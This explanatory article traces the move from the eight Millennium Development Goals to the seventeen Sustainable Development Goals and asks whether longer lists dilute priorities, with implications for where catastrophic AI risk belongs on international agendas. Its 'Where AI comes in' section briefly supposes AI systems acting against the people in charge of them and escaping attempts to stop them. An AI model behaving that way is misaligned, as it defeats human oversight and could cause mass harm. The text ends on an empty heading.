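# From eight Millennium Development Goals to seventeen Sustainable Development Goals: a precedent for priority dilution in international AI agendas

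## The two sets of goals and why AI policy cites them

The Millennium Development Goals (MDGs) and the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are two successive United Nations (UN) lists of aims for human welfare and the environment. The eight MDGs covered the years 2000 to 2015 and dealt mainly with poverty, health and schooling in developing countries. The seventeen SDGs replaced them in 2015, run until 2030 and apply to every country. Some people who want governments to concentrate on the gravest dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) fear that a broad international agenda would draw attention away from them, and they cite the move from the MDGs to the SDGs as a precedent. It is disputed whether the longer list of goals did draw attention away from the most important ones.

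A global development goal is a public promise that governments make together, with a deadline. No court can enforce it, and a country that falls short may face criticism but no penalty. The UN General Assembly adopted the SDGs without a vote in its 2015 resolution *Transforming our world*. The resolution's targets are "aspirational and global", and each government sets its own national targets, guided by the global ones and by its own circumstances. Governments are also mainly responsible for reviewing their own progress, while a UN forum oversees the review worldwide.

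The SDG framework has three levels. A goal is a broad aim, such as good health for everyone. A target is a more specific outcome under that goal, and an indicator is a statistic used to track the target. Governments agreed the SDGs and their targets in September 2015, but the General Assembly did not adopt the indicators until July 2017.

More specific targets are not always numerical. SDG target 1.1 is to eradicate extreme poverty, defined as living on less than $1.25 a day, by 2030. Statisticians can check that much more easily than target 1.b, which is to create "sound policy frameworks" for reducing poverty. Only about 30 percent of the SDG targets state an explicit quantity, according to *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026), a review by the IAEG-SDGs, the expert group responsible for the indicators. The MDGs also had unquantified targets, such as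 integrating "the principles of sustainable development" into countries' policies.

Target 1.b is also a means-of-implementation target, which means it concerns money, technology, trade or capacity rather than an outcome in people's lives or the environment. Under the first sixteen SDGs, these targets have letters and the outcome targets have numbers, so Goal 1 has targets 1.1 to 1.5, followed by 1.a and 1.b. Goal 17 consists entirely of means-of-implementation targets.

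### What is on the two lists

The United Nations' *Official list of MDGs* (2015) has eight headings:

1. Eradicate extreme poverty and hunger
2. Achieve universal primary education
3. Promote gender equality and empower women
4. Reduce child mortality
5. Improve maternal health
6. Combat HIV/AIDS, malaria and other diseases
7. Ensure environmental sustainability
8. Develop a global partnership for development

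The first seven Millennium Development Goals are each about a condition to improve, while the eighth is mostly about what richer countries should do for poorer ones through aid, trade, debt relief, medicines and technology.

The table below groups the seventeen SDGs by subject to make them easier to take in. The resolution itself does not divide the goals this way. The number of targets under each goal, in brackets, comes from *THE 17 GOALS*, the United Nations' online list.

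| Subject | Goals, with number of targets | Targets in all |
|---|---|---|
| Basic needs and equal treatment | 1 poverty (7), 2 hunger and farming (8), 3 health (13), 4 education (10), 5 gender equality (9), 6 water and sanitation (8) | 55 |
| Economy and cities | 7 energy (5), 8 growth and work (12), 9 industry and infrastructure (8), 10 inequality (10), 11 cities (10) | 45 |
| Environment | 12 consumption and production (11), 13 climate (5), 14 oceans (10), 15 land and biodiversity (12) | 38 |
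| Institutions and cooperation | 16 peace and justice (12), 17 means of implementation (19) | 31 |

The SDGs rearranged the subjects of the MDGs as well as adding new ones. Hunger, decent work, water and sanitation, and the condition of slums were targets in the MDGs, and each now has a goal of its own or a large part of one. Child mortality, maternal health, and the fight against HIV and malaria each had a separate Millennium goal, and all are now targets within the single health goal. Energy, inequality within and between countries, and peace and justice had no Millennium goal, but each now has its own.

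The SDGs have no official ranking. In the resolution that adopted them, governments describe the goals as "integrated and indivisible" and give the means-of-implementation targets the same importance as the rest. Yet the resolution also contains some statements of priority. Governments call eradicating poverty the greatest global challenge and an indispensable requirement for sustainable development. They also pledge to try to reach the people furthest behind first, which sets an order of priority among people but not among subjects.

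### Counting the goals, and the countries

The number of MDG targets varies from source to source because it changed partway through the MDG period. The UN Statistics Division's *Goals, targets and indicators* (2005) lists 8 goals, 18 targets and 48 indicators. The official list of January 2008 has 21 targets and 60 indicators.

The difference dates from a 2005 UN summit, where leaders committed themselves to four more targets, according to the UN Statistical Commission's *indicators for monitoring the Millennium Development Goals* (2007). These were full employment and decent work, universal access to reproductive health care, universal access to HIV treatment, and a slower loss of biodiversity. Adding four targets to the original 18 would make 22, but the later list has 21 because the older target on work for young people appears to have been merged into the new employment target, which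 covers "women and young people". Both published figures are therefore right for their dates.

| | MDGs | SDGs |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2000–2015 | 2015–2030 |
| Goals | 8 | 17 |
| Targets | 18, later 21 | 169 |
| Indicators | 48, later 60 | 234 |
| Scope | Developing countries, with richer countries mainly as donors and trading partners | All countries |

The UN Statistics Division's *SDG Indicators* currently lists 234 different indicators, reflecting the changes of March 2026. The list has 251 entries because thirteen indicators appear under two or three targets each.

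Between the Millennium Development Goals and the SDGs, the number of goals roughly doubled, while the number of targets grew about eightfold from the later MDG total and the number of indicators about fourfold. The average number of targets per goal rose from fewer than three to ten, so the phrase "from eight to seventeen" understates how many more specific promises governments made. The count of targets is also a rough measure, since some targets contain several promises. SDG target 1.4, for example, covers basic services, land ownership, inheritance, natural resources, new technology and financial services. The SDGs have fewer indicators per target, about 1.4 compared with nearly 3 on the later Millennium list.

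The change in scope is at least as important as the increase in the number of goals. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, publishes a note to the Millennium list that describes the goals as a partnership between developed and developing countries. In practice, developing countries were to cut poverty and disease, while several indicators under Goal 8 measured what richer countries contributed, such as aid as a share of national income.

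Under the SDGs, every government has goals to meet at home. Target 1.2, for example, is to cut at least by half the proportion of people in poverty "according to national definitions", so a rich country where almost nobody lives on $1.25 a day still has a target to meet under its own poverty line. This may explain part of the list's growth, because an agenda for all countries has to include problems that rich countries have not solved, such as wasteful consumption. A list for poor countries could leave out many of these.

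### One goal, followed down to its indicator

Maternal health appears on both lists, and it shows how the three levels fit together. Among the MDGs it was Goal 5. Target 5.A was to reduce the maternal mortality ratio by three quarters between 1990 and 2015, and indicator 5.1 was the ratio itself. Among the SDGs the same concern comes under Goal 3, "Ensure healthy lives and promote well-being for all at all ages". Target 3.1 is to reduce the global ratio to less than 70 deaths per 100,000 live births by 2030, and indicator 3.1.1 is again the ratio:

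maternal mortality ratio = (maternal deaths ÷ live births) × 100,000

A country with 500,000 live births and 1,000 maternal deaths in a year would have a maternal mortality ratio of 200 deaths per 100,000 live births. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN agency responsible for this indicator, counts a death as maternal if the woman dies during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from a cause that the pregnancy or its management produced or made worse (*SDG indicator metadata*, 2024). This excludes deaths from unrelated accidents.

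The maternal mortality ratio is hard to measure because many countries do not register every death or record the wrong cause. WHO and its partner agencies therefore start with the share of all deaths among women aged 15 to 49 that are maternal. They multiply this share by the total number of deaths in that group, divide by the number of live births, and use a statistical model to fill the gaps. For 2020, WHO estimates a global ratio of 223 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births, with an 80 percent chance that the true value lies between 202 and 255.

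The UN Statistics Division puts the maternal mortality ratio at 328 deaths per 100,000 live births in 2000, 228 in 2015 and 197 in 2023. Reaching the target of below 70 by 2030 would require a fall of nearly two thirds in seven years, compared with about 14 percent in the eight years from 2015 to 2023. The target is very far off, although smaller changes in the ratio are uncertain because the range for 2020 alone is wider than the whole estimated fall since 2015. The ratio also reflects every influence on maternal deaths, so it does not directly show the effect of the goals.

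In this example the target stayed precise, with a number and a deadline both before and after 2015, but its rank changed. Maternal health used to be one of eight goals, and maternal mortality is now one of 169 targets. The effect of this change can't be determined from the lists alone. Ministers and donors may have come to care less about maternal health. The change may also have made no difference, if health ministries and WHO went on with the same work. A wider health goal may even have helped, because mothers depend on the same clinics as everyone else.

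### Where AI comes in

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Such harm might come from people using AI as a weapon, for instance to help design a pathogen, or from AI systems that act against the wishes of the people in charge of them and that nobody manages to stop. Lost jobs, biased decisions and fraud can also be serious, but they ordinarily fall outside this definition because their scale is smaller.

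People disagree widely about how likely such a catastrophe is. Those who think it likely enough for governments to act on can still disagree about how to put it on the agenda. Governments have met about AI at a series of summits since 2023. They could give catastrophic risk its own meeting, treaty or body, or they could make it one item on an agenda that also covers jobs, discrimination, economic growth and poorer countries' access to the technology.

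There is a plausible case for either a narrow or a wide agenda. Ministers, diplomats and technical staff have limited time, and a long agenda lets a government work on the items it finds easy and still say it is taking part. This would be dilution, in which a priority loses out because other items join its agenda. But a narrow agenda may fail to bring in governments whose first concern with AI is something other than catastrophe, and some of them may be needed later, since a dangerous system or a pathogen would not stay within the borders of the countries that attended. A wider agenda gives those governments a reason to attend, and it might also keep the subject under discussion in years when interest in catastrophe is low.

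A precedent is attractive because arguments of this kind are easy to make on both sides. The two lists come from the same organisation, one directly followed the other, and they share many subjects, so an item such as maternal mortality can be compared before and after the list grew. But other changes make it hard to isolate the effect of a longer list. A small group of officials drafted the MDGs, while a much more open negotiation produced the SDGs. The scope also widened as the list lengthened, and conditions outside the UN changed.

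Two questions remain. Did the priorities of the Millennium Development Goals lose attention, money, accountability or precise wording because governments added so many others? And how much should the answer matter to a government deciding where catastrophic AI risk belongs on an international agenda?

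## What dilution means and how it could be detected

An agenda item is diluted if adding other items causes it to receive less than it otherwise would have. The comparison is with a shorter list in the same year, under the same governments and economic conditions. Nobody can observe that alternative, so anyone who says that the SDGs diluted the Millennium priorities has to estimate what those priorities would have received without the extra goals.

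Goal proliferation is much easier to establish than dilution, because it only requires counting. The number of goals rose from eight to seventeen regardless of what happened to maternal health or schooling afterwards, and an agenda can grow without diluting any of its priorities.

An item can also lose money because there is less money for everything. Preliminary figures from the OECD (2026), an intergovernmental body that compiles statistics on aid, show that aid from the main donor governments fell by 23.1 percent in real terms in 2025, to about its 2015 level. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 percent. A clinic that lost its funding that year might well have lost it however many goals were on the list.

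Aid figures for separate sectors do not necessarily show whether dilution has occurred. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) puts the fall in aid between 2024 and 2026 at 29 to 46 percent for health and 22.2 percent for education. The OECD lacked sector data for 2025, so it assumed that each donor would divide its projected total among sectors as it had in 2024. The projected fall is larger for health mainly because the donors making the deepest cuts had been prominent in health. Apart from an allowance for uncertainty about American health aid, this method holds each donor's priorities constant, so it cannot reveal dilution.

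Deliberate reprioritization is harder to separate from dilution. In late 2005 China's central government began judging city mayors and Party secretaries mainly on cuts in sulphur dioxide, an air pollutant. Chen, Li and Lu (2018), in *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats*, found that the change reduced emissions and also slowed economic growth. Growth lost out to another goal, as it could under dilution, but here the leadership had chosen to rank that goal first.

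A rough test for dilution is to imagine that governments went back to the short list without changing their views on what matters. A diluted item would regain the effort it had lost, but one that governments had demoted would not. In practice, dilution and demotion can overlap, since a government may want a longer list because it wants more effort on a subject that the old list left out.

### Shares, totals and thresholds

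The basic arithmetic is simple:

amount an item receives = its share × the total

If the total is shared equally, each item receives an eighth on a list of eight and a seventeenth on a list of seventeen. When the list grows from eight to seventeen, the total must therefore grow by a factor of at least 17/8, or about 2.1, for each item to receive as much as before. Real shares are unequal, but the same reasoning applies. A priority whose share falls from 30 to 20 percent needs a total 1.5 times as large to keep the same amount.

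This calculation compares an item's funding with its own past funding, but the definition compares it with what the item would have received had the list not grown. Suppose a budget of 80 gives eight items 10 each. The list then grows to seventeen and the budget to 170, so each original item still receives 10 and appears to have lost nothing. Spending records alone can't show whether this is dilution. If the budget would have reached 170 anyway, each of the original eight would have received about 21 on the shorter list, and the additions have reduced its funding by more than half. If the budget grew only because the new items attracted new donors, there is no dilution.

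Some totals are also much harder to increase than others. Aid budgets can double over a decade, but a two-day meeting of ministers has perhaps sixteen working hours. That allows two hours for each of eight items and less than an hour for each of seventeen.

Small reductions matter most where an activity needs a minimum amount of money to work, as a vaccination campaign needs enough to buy refrigerators. In a hypothetical example, a budget of 100 is shared equally among items that each achieve nothing with less than 10. If there are eight items, each receives 12.5 and all of them work, but if there are seventeen, each receives about 5.9 and none does. The same budget could still give ten of the seventeen the 10 they need, so the failure comes from spreading the money evenly over a long list. Governments could avoid it through selective implementation, which means acting on only some items,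 but the priority might then be among the seven that receive nothing.

Without a threshold, spreading money across more items can produce more benefit overall. Early spending on a problem often achieves more than later spending, because the cheapest opportunities go first. If benefit rises with the square root of spending, a budget of 100 split evenly among eight equal items produces about 28 units of benefit, while the same budget split among seventeen produces about 41. The benefit from each of the original items still falls, from about 3.5 units to 2.4. A longer list can therefore dilute a priority and still improve the result for the whole agenda, so critics of the longer list must also argue that the priority matters more than the items that gained.

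### Four kinds of dilution

An item can lose attention, resources, accountability or precise wording, and each loss leaves different evidence.

| Kind | Evidence that would show it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Less time at meetings and less space in speeches and national plans than the item would have had on a shorter list | Interest may have been fading already |
| Resources | Less money or fewer staff than a credible estimate of what the shorter list would have brought | A smaller share of a larger total can be more money |
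| Accountability | Fewer reviews of the item, no ministry in charge of it, or weaker criticism after a missed target | More reporting can come with less scrutiny |
| Wording | Successive drafts in which a number or deadline disappears as negotiators make room for other items | Some governments may have opposed the number in any case |

Changes in wording are the easiest to trace because negotiators usually keep their drafts. A priority can also keep its precise wording after it loses rank, as maternal mortality did in 2015.

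A longer list of goals might weaken accountability. Officials work partly to build a reputation, and outsiders find it harder to judge an official who pursues many aims. *The economics of career concerns, part II* presents a model in which giving a government agency several missions weakens its officials' incentives, especially when outsiders are unsure which missions the agency is pursuing.

Some evidence from American federal agencies fits this. Young Han Chun compared measures of how ambiguous agencies' goals were with their employees' answers to a survey. Managers were less effective where it was unclear which goals had priority. Ambiguity about how to carry out or evaluate goals was associated with poorer results on all four measures of performance, including productivity and the quality of work. These are correlations, and a badly run agency may simply write vaguer goals. Still, they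 suggest that the clarity of a list may matter at least as much as its length.

Spending is easier to count than attention or accountability, but estimates of it can still differ widely. *How HIV/AIDS scale-up has impacted on non-HIV priority services in Zambia* cites two estimates of the share of the world's health aid that went to HIV in 2007, 23 percent and 47 percent. When estimates differ by that much, a change of a few points in an item's share would be hard to interpret.

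### Estimating what would have happened

Aid for HIV/AIDS shows how researchers can look for a loss of resources, because it grew so fast that it might have taken money from other health programmes. The Center for Global Development's *Is Donor Spending on AIDS a "Gross Misallocation of Resources"?* (2008) describes Jeremy Shiffman's study of donors' commitments, which found that the share of health aid going to AIDS rose from about 5 percent in 1992–93 to about 30 percent in 2003–05. Total health aid grew from $2.7 billion to $11.1 billion over the same period, after adjustment for inflation. So although the share left for everything else fell from about 95 to 70 percent, the amount roughly tripled, from about $2.6 billion to $7.8 billion. Among the broad categories of other health aid, only family planning received less than before.

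This does not rule out dilution. As the Center for Global Development post points out, the other programmes might have grown faster if donors had spent less on AIDS. They might also have grown more slowly, since the epidemic drew attention to health in poor countries generally.

Lordan, Tang and Carmignani (2011), in *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?*, tested whether more HIV aid went with less aid for other health needs. They used a regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity varies with another while holding other influences constant, and allowed for differences between recipient countries and changes over time. They found a large displacement of malaria aid and also displacement of general funding for health systems, but none for tuberculosis. So an added priority can affect other priorities quite differently, even while total funding grows.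 The result falls short of proof, because a donor that came to see malaria as less urgent in some country could produce the same pattern.

A stronger design needs a comparison group. In their study of Chinese cities, Chen and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change over time in places that a new rule affects strongly with the change in places that it affects weakly or not at all. Anything that influences both groups equally, such as a national recession, cancels out.

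Every UN member adopted all the SDGs at once, so there is no group of countries without them to use as a comparison. Researchers could instead compare issues, such as maternal health, which lost its own goal, and education, which kept one. But money that moved from maternal health to education would then count twice, once as a loss and once as a gain, and the estimate would exaggerate the damage.

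### Why a short list has costs too

A short list may also distort effort. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model a worker who divides limited effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores has a reason to drill the basic skills that the tests cover and to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

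In the simplest version of the model, effort is equally burdensome whatever the task, so the worker compares only the rewards. If only the measured task earns a bonus, the worker puts all their effort into it. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the neglected task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus. This result relies on their assumption that people will do some work without a bonus.

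When the tasks compete less completely, a bonus can be worthwhile. If the employer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, their formula for the best reward reduces to:

reward for the measured task = B₁ − k × B₂

Here B₁ is the benefit of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the benefit of a little more effort on the unmeasured one, and k is the effort the unmeasured task loses for each unit the measured task gains. With invented values of 10 for B₁, 8 for B₂ and 0.5 for k, the best reward is 6. If the tasks compete one for one, k is 1 and the best reward falls to 2. If they help each other, as they might in a clinic that treats mothers and children together, k is negative and the best reward should exceed 10.

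Governments are in a similar position to the teacher if aid and praise depend on their progress towards eight goals. Critics of the MDGs complained that subjects left off the list suffered. The comparison is loose, because governments answer to voters and many donors rather than to one employer, and they face little penalty for missing a goal. Chinese cities are a closer match, since their officials face both a minimum standard for air quality and strong rewards for growth. *Hybrid Contracts, Multitasking, and Incentives* (Cao, Weng and colleagues, 2023) found from daily data that the air got worse once a city was certain to meet its target, so the target clearly influenced effort. But officials did not simply give up once they were certain to miss it, as air quality then tended to improve, though less so where the pressure for growth was greater.

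A longer list corrects the distortion only if officials can track the new items about as well as the old ones. Since most SDG targets state no quantity, governments could go on favouring those that do. The model supports separating tasks instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that each task should have one person responsible for it, and that hard-to-measure tasks should go to different people from the easy-to-measure ones and carry weaker rewards. Among international institutions, the nearest equivalent is a dedicated regime, meaning a treaty, body or fund for a single problem. They warn, however, that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks.

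There is also a theoretical case for naming only some of the goals that matter. *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (2009) reports computer simulations of organisations with many weakly related goals. Performance stalled because people could not find changes that were good for every goal at once. If a given change had an independent one-in-two chance of advancing each goal, the chance that it advanced all of them would be 1 in 256 for eight goals and 1 in 131,072 for seventeen. Real governments accept trade-offs, so they would not get stuck so completely. In the simulations, a subset of the goals guided people better than the full list. A short list can get an organisation moving and still lead it to neglect the goals left out, so this result contradicts the multitask model less than it may seem to.

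### Hard cases

An added item may bring its own money, so the other items' shares can fall even if none of them receives less. Support for Ukraine rose from $1 billion in 2021 to $18.6 billion in 2023 and drove total aid up by 20 percent, according to the OECD. Direct aid from donor governments to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 7.2 percent between 2021 and 2024, but the money reaching the region through multilateral organisations grew by 23.4 percent. By the definition, support for Ukraine diluted aid to the region only if the region would have received more from the two channels together without the war. New money can also use up something that does not grow with it, such as the time of a small aid ministry.

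Other additions lead to no action. *'Show me the money'* (Carroll, Ruzgar and colleagues, 2024) points out that the SDGs emphasise the general capacity of health systems more than the MDGs did. Yet programmes against particular diseases received between 88 and 98 percent of American health aid in every year from 2008 to 2019, with no lasting shift after 2015. An item that nobody funds can't dilute the resources for other items, but it may still take up negotiating time and add to officials' reporting, so it could dilute attention or accountability.

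A priority may also have had very little funding to begin with. Diseases such as cancer and diabetes had no target among the MDGs, and Carroll and colleagues found only about $50,000 of American aid for them in 2019, a year after the OECD first added a category for them to its database. *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning* describes their share of aid as low for the harm they do. A shorter list would probably have left these diseases out altogether, so their neglect is not dilution.

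Even a neglected item can suffer dilution if it was about to receive more attention or money. Catastrophic AI risk had little place in diplomacy before the AI summits, so there was hardly any earlier level from which it could fall. Dilution would mean that it received less attention or money under a wider agenda than it would have under a narrower one.

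## How the Millennium list stayed short, and what it achieved

The Millennium Development Goals began as a selection from a much longer set of promises governments had made at UN conferences in the 1990s. Hulme (2009), in *The Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, uses official documents and interviews with participants to trace the selection through a series of lists. Different people controlled each list, and some subjects were dropped and later restored.

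### From conference promises to donors' targets

According to Hulme, ministers before 1990 often announced a grand target, did little about it, and then agreed to the same target or a weaker one with a later deadline. The 1990 World Summit for Children went better. Governments set specific goals for child and maternal deaths, schooling, malnutrition and water, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, pressed them to follow up. About 155 countries submitted national plans, and more than 100 ran surveys to monitor progress.

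Conferences on the environment, population, social development, women, cities and food followed. At the 1994 population conference in Cairo, governments took up reproductive health, which includes family planning and people's freedom to decide whether and when to have children. By 1996 the conferences had produced "too many recommendations on too many subjects", in the words of Colin Bradford, an American aid official.

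Donor governments made the first selection through the OECD's Development Assistance Committee, which faced falling aid budgets and wanted something that would appeal to politicians and voters at home. In 1995 the committee set up a small group, whose staff drew up a list from the conference declarations. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) did not lobby at the group's meetings as they did at UN summits.

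Even this small group disagreed about how long the list should be. Its British and Japanese members wanted a single goal, reducing income poverty through economic growth. The Americans wanted several, because "poverty" was an unpopular cause in American politics, while getting children into school and keeping mothers alive were easier to defend. A longer list would also win over more NGOs, since most would find one of their own causes on it. The group compromised by putting income poverty first and adding social and environmental targets.

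The committee published these International Development Goals in May 1996. They included primary schooling for all by 2015, large cuts in child and maternal deaths, and access to reproductive health care. At Japan's insistence, the target on gender equality covered only schooling. The group also left out a proposal called 20/20, under which developing countries would spend 20 percent of their budgets, and donors 20 percent of their aid, on basic social services. The goals did not cover inequality either, although the UN Development Programme (UNDP) stressed it in its own list in 1997.

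Hulme found no sign that the short list had much practical effect at first in many of the countries that had agreed to it, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) barely noticed it. The list gained support after May 1997, when Clare Short became Britain's development minister and had her staff ask how each project contributed to the goals. She and the development ministers of Germany, the Netherlands and Norway then campaigned for the list among other donors and at the World Bank.

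### How the UN's list and the donors' list became one

Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, wanted a declaration every member could accept at the Millennium Summit in September 2000. The goals in his April 2000 draft left out reproductive health, maternal mortality and child mortality. The Vatican, which is only an observer at the UN, had worked against reproductive health with a few conservative governments, including those of Sudan, Libya and Iran. These governments belonged to the G77, a group of about 130 developing countries that decides by consensus, so a handful of members could set the whole group's position. They suspected that the maternal mortality goal was a covert way to promote reproductive rights, so they blocked it too. Hulme could not establish why child mortality was missing.

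Over the summer, health agencies and women's organisations got child and maternal mortality back into the text, but reproductive health stayed out. UN officials settled other disputes by ranking the promises. They put those that would go forward to a plan of action in paragraph 19 of the Millennium Declaration and the rest in paragraph 20. A government could therefore get its subject into the declaration without making it a priority.

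The UN now had two lists, because in June 2000 Annan had also endorsed the donors' goals in a joint report with the OECD, the World Bank and the IMF. At a World Bank meeting in March 2001, Mark Malloch-Brown, the head of UNDP, argued for the Declaration's goals. Bradford defended the donors' goals, then photocopied a handwritten page showing how the two lists could be matched. Officials from the four organisations merged the lists, and in September 2001 the Millennium Development Goals appeared in a four-page annex to a UN report.

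The table follows several subjects through the four main lists, as Hulme describes them.

| Subject | Donors' goals, 1996 | Annan's draft, April 2000 | Declaration, September 2000 | MDGs, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child mortality | Yes | No | Yes | Goal 4 |
| Maternal mortality | Yes | No | Yes | Goal 5 |
| Reproductive health | Yes | No | No | No, but contraceptive use is an indicator |
| Gender equality | Schooling only | Schooling only | Schooling, with the wider aim in paragraph 20 | Goal 3, with a target on schooling |
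| HIV/AIDS | No | Yes | Yes, with other diseases | Goal 6 |
| New technology | No | Yes | Paragraph 20 | A target under Goal 8 |
| Duties of rich countries | No | Yes | Yes, without dates | Goal 8, without dates |

Malloch-Brown recalls the drafting as almost casual, with a handful of UN staff working to a printer's deadline and nearly forgetting to include the environment. That may be a fair description of the last few months, but the list also rested on more than five years of negotiation. Hulme adds that the officials had to check with their headquarters how much change governments, and powerful outsiders such as the Vatican, would accept. The omission of reproductive health was a political concession, whereas forgetting the environment would have been an oversight, since the donors' list already had an environmental goal.

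The officials left out other subjects because they drew only on the part of the Declaration about development and poverty. Peace, human rights and democratic government were in the Declaration but got no goal. Inequality got only a single indicator, the poorest fifth's share of national consumption.

The officials added a goal on the duties of rich countries, which Caliari notes was missing from the two earlier publications that supplied most of the list. Rich countries accepted it on condition that it stayed vague. None of its targets had a date, and many of its indicators had no number attached.

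### Objections to the closed process

Developing countries were to do most of the work but had little say in choosing the goals. Their representatives attended two consultations on the donors' list, and Short was surprised that some African and Asian leaders were unenthusiastic about it. The complaint applied more strongly to the selection of the goals than to the aims themselves, since all 189 UN members had approved the Declaration. Some UNDP staff also objected to giving every country the same targets rather than letting each set its own.

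Women's organisations were angry that the MDGs had reduced the broad programme agreed at the 1995 women's conference in Beijing to equal schooling. The campaigner Peggy Antrobus called the MDGs a "Major Distracting Gimmick". More radical groups complained that the goals addressed the symptoms of poverty but not the workings of the world economy.

The United States made a similar complaint for a different reason. In August 2005 its ambassador to the UN, John Bolton, wrote that his government supported the goals in the Declaration, but that UN officials had produced the MDGs and governments had "never formally ratified" them. The closed process had kept the list short, but it also gave a reluctant government a reason to disown the list.

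Yet a more open process would not have pleased all the critics. Hulme observes that gender equality and reproductive health did better when donors or international officials were in charge than when the General Assembly was, because a few states could block them there. The General Assembly was better at pressing for duties on rich countries. If all governments had negotiated the final list in 2001, it might well have contained more about trade and debt and less about women's health.

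Governments added targets on reproductive health and decent work in 2005, but experts took three years to specify them, which left only seven years before the deadline.

### Did progress speed up?

The UN judged the goals a success. According to the *Millennium Development Goals Report*, a summary from the UN Environment Programme, the world halved poverty five years early and 90 percent of children in developing regions were receiving primary education. But as *Seven Million Lives Saved*, a study of child deaths for the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, points out, the goals did not necessarily cause the progress made towards them. Most of the numerical targets measured change from 1990, so progress made in the decade before the goals existed also counted.

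A better test is whether progress became faster. The same Brookings study cites UN estimates that the death rate of children under five in the developing world fell by 50 percent between 1990 and 2013, and by 40 percent between 2000 and 2013. These figures imply a fall of about 17 percent between 1990 and 2000, so the annual rate of decline roughly doubled, from about 1.8 percent in the 1990s to 3.9 percent afterwards.

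McArthur and Rasmussen (2017), in *Change of Pace*, looked for such changes across many of the subjects on the list, and warned that cause and effect are hard to make out. Their updated article of 2018, also called *Change of pace*, applies three tests. They count the countries where progress was faster after 2000 than before. They use t-tests, which show whether a difference between two averages is larger than chance would readily explain, to compare countries' mean rates of progress. They also estimate how many lives were saved, or improved in other ways, because progress beat the earlier trend. For deaths, the calculation for each year has this form:

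extra lives saved = (death rate on the old trend − actual death rate) × number of people at risk

Suppose a country with a million births a year has a child death rate of 100 per 1,000 in 2000. If the rate had been falling by 2 percent a year and now falls by 4 percent, after ten years it is about 66 instead of 82. That means roughly 15,000 fewer child deaths in that year alone.

McArthur and Rasmussen found that progress sped up on most indicators in low-income countries and in sub-Saharan Africa. In The New Dawn's *Lessons From an Age of Progress*, McArthur estimates that faster progress saved roughly 25 million lives between 2001 and 2015, mostly those of young children and people with HIV/AIDS. McArthur and Rasmussen attribute 7.7 million saved lives to progress on HIV/AIDS and about 3.2 million to progress on tuberculosis.

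These totals depend on which earlier trend is used as the baseline. If child deaths in the example had already been falling by 3 percent a year, the same later progress would save about 7,000 children in the tenth year, less than half as many. For this reason, Brookings' *Six things to know about child survival since 2000* describes two baselines: average progress from 1990 to 2000, and progress from 1996 to 2001, because many countries were already doing better in the late 1990s. It estimates that at least 7.5 million extra children's lives have been saved since the goals were launched.

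Friedman (2013), in *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, used an interrupted time series, a method for finding a point where a trend bends or jumps. He used the data to estimate the most likely year of any change, between 1992 and 2008, instead of assuming it was 2000. A change before 2001 could not be due to the MDGs. For comparison, he ran the same test on control indicators, which were not on the Millennium list and which the goals were unlikely to have affected directly.

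Progress on about half of the MDG indicators neither sped up nor slowed down at any point, and progress on about a third sped up before 2001. Friedman analysed the poorest countries and a wider group, each with and without the countries that most influenced the results. Only one indicator, developing countries' debt payments, improved faster from 2001 onwards in all four analyses. Infant mortality, under-five mortality and HIV among young people had all begun to improve faster by 2000.

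The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. If child deaths began to fall faster in 1997, progress after 2000 would still beat the average for the 1990s, so McArthur and Rasmussen would count lives saved after 2000 even though Friedman would date the change to before the goals. Friedman accepts that the goals may have kept earlier improvements going or prevented a slowdown, and that they may have sped up progress in sub-Saharan Africa or in countries that depend heavily on aid. But his separate analysis of the poorest countries gave the same general result as his wider one.

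Friedman's detailed results cover nineteen series but leave out income poverty, hunger, primary schooling and maternal mortality. His search for a change ended in 2008, so he could not have found one that came later.

If governments and donors had responded to the goals as intended, public health spending, immunisation, and access to water and sanitation should all have risen after the Declaration and reduced child deaths. *Did the Millennium Development Goals change trends in child mortality?*, written for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, examined 129 developing countries. Child deaths did fall faster between 2000 and 2010, but across the whole sample the goals did not appear to be the reason.

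Child survival and HIV treatment seem to have improved much faster in the MDG years than in the 1990s as a whole, especially in poor countries. The figure of 25 million lives measures the size of that change. It is unknown how much of the change the goals caused, but several improvements started early, which counts against giving the goals most of the credit.

### Did aid follow the list?

The goals could have worked by bringing in money. Kenny and Sumner call the Declaration a "legally toothless document" that did not set out how to reach its goals, so any effect depended on what governments and donors chose to do. Aid did rise. Friedman cites UN figures showing that donor funding for population activities, which include HIV/AIDS work as well as family planning, grew nearly fivefold in real terms between 1999 and 2009.

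In the United States, the increase had other causes. President George W. Bush announced an extra $5 billion a year at a UN conference on development finance in Monterrey, Mexico, in March 2002. Hulme traces the decision to new thinking about foreign policy after the attacks of September 2001, to Bush's ties with the Mexican president, and to lobbying by the singer Bono and by Christian conservatives. His administration refused for years to recognise the MDGs, but the conference gave governments an occasion to endorse them, and it would have been hard for Bush to attend without offering something.

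In Britain the link is clearer, although it began with the donors' list. Short used the goals to decide what her department should fund and to win public support for aid. The aid budget grew partly because it was only about 0.75 percent of public spending in 1997, so a new government that had promised to keep to its predecessor's spending limits could afford a large increase. The list probably influenced how Britain spent its aid more than how much it gave.

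Comparing aid for subjects on the list with aid for subjects left off it may not show the list's effect, because donors helped write the list. If money went to primary schools and child health after 2001, it may have gone there because donors already preferred those causes. Reproductive health is a more useful case because many donors supported it but politics kept it off the list. Shiffman found that aid for family planning fell, which fits the idea that unlisted subjects lose money, but most of the years he studied came before the MDGs.

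### What the targets encouraged governments to neglect

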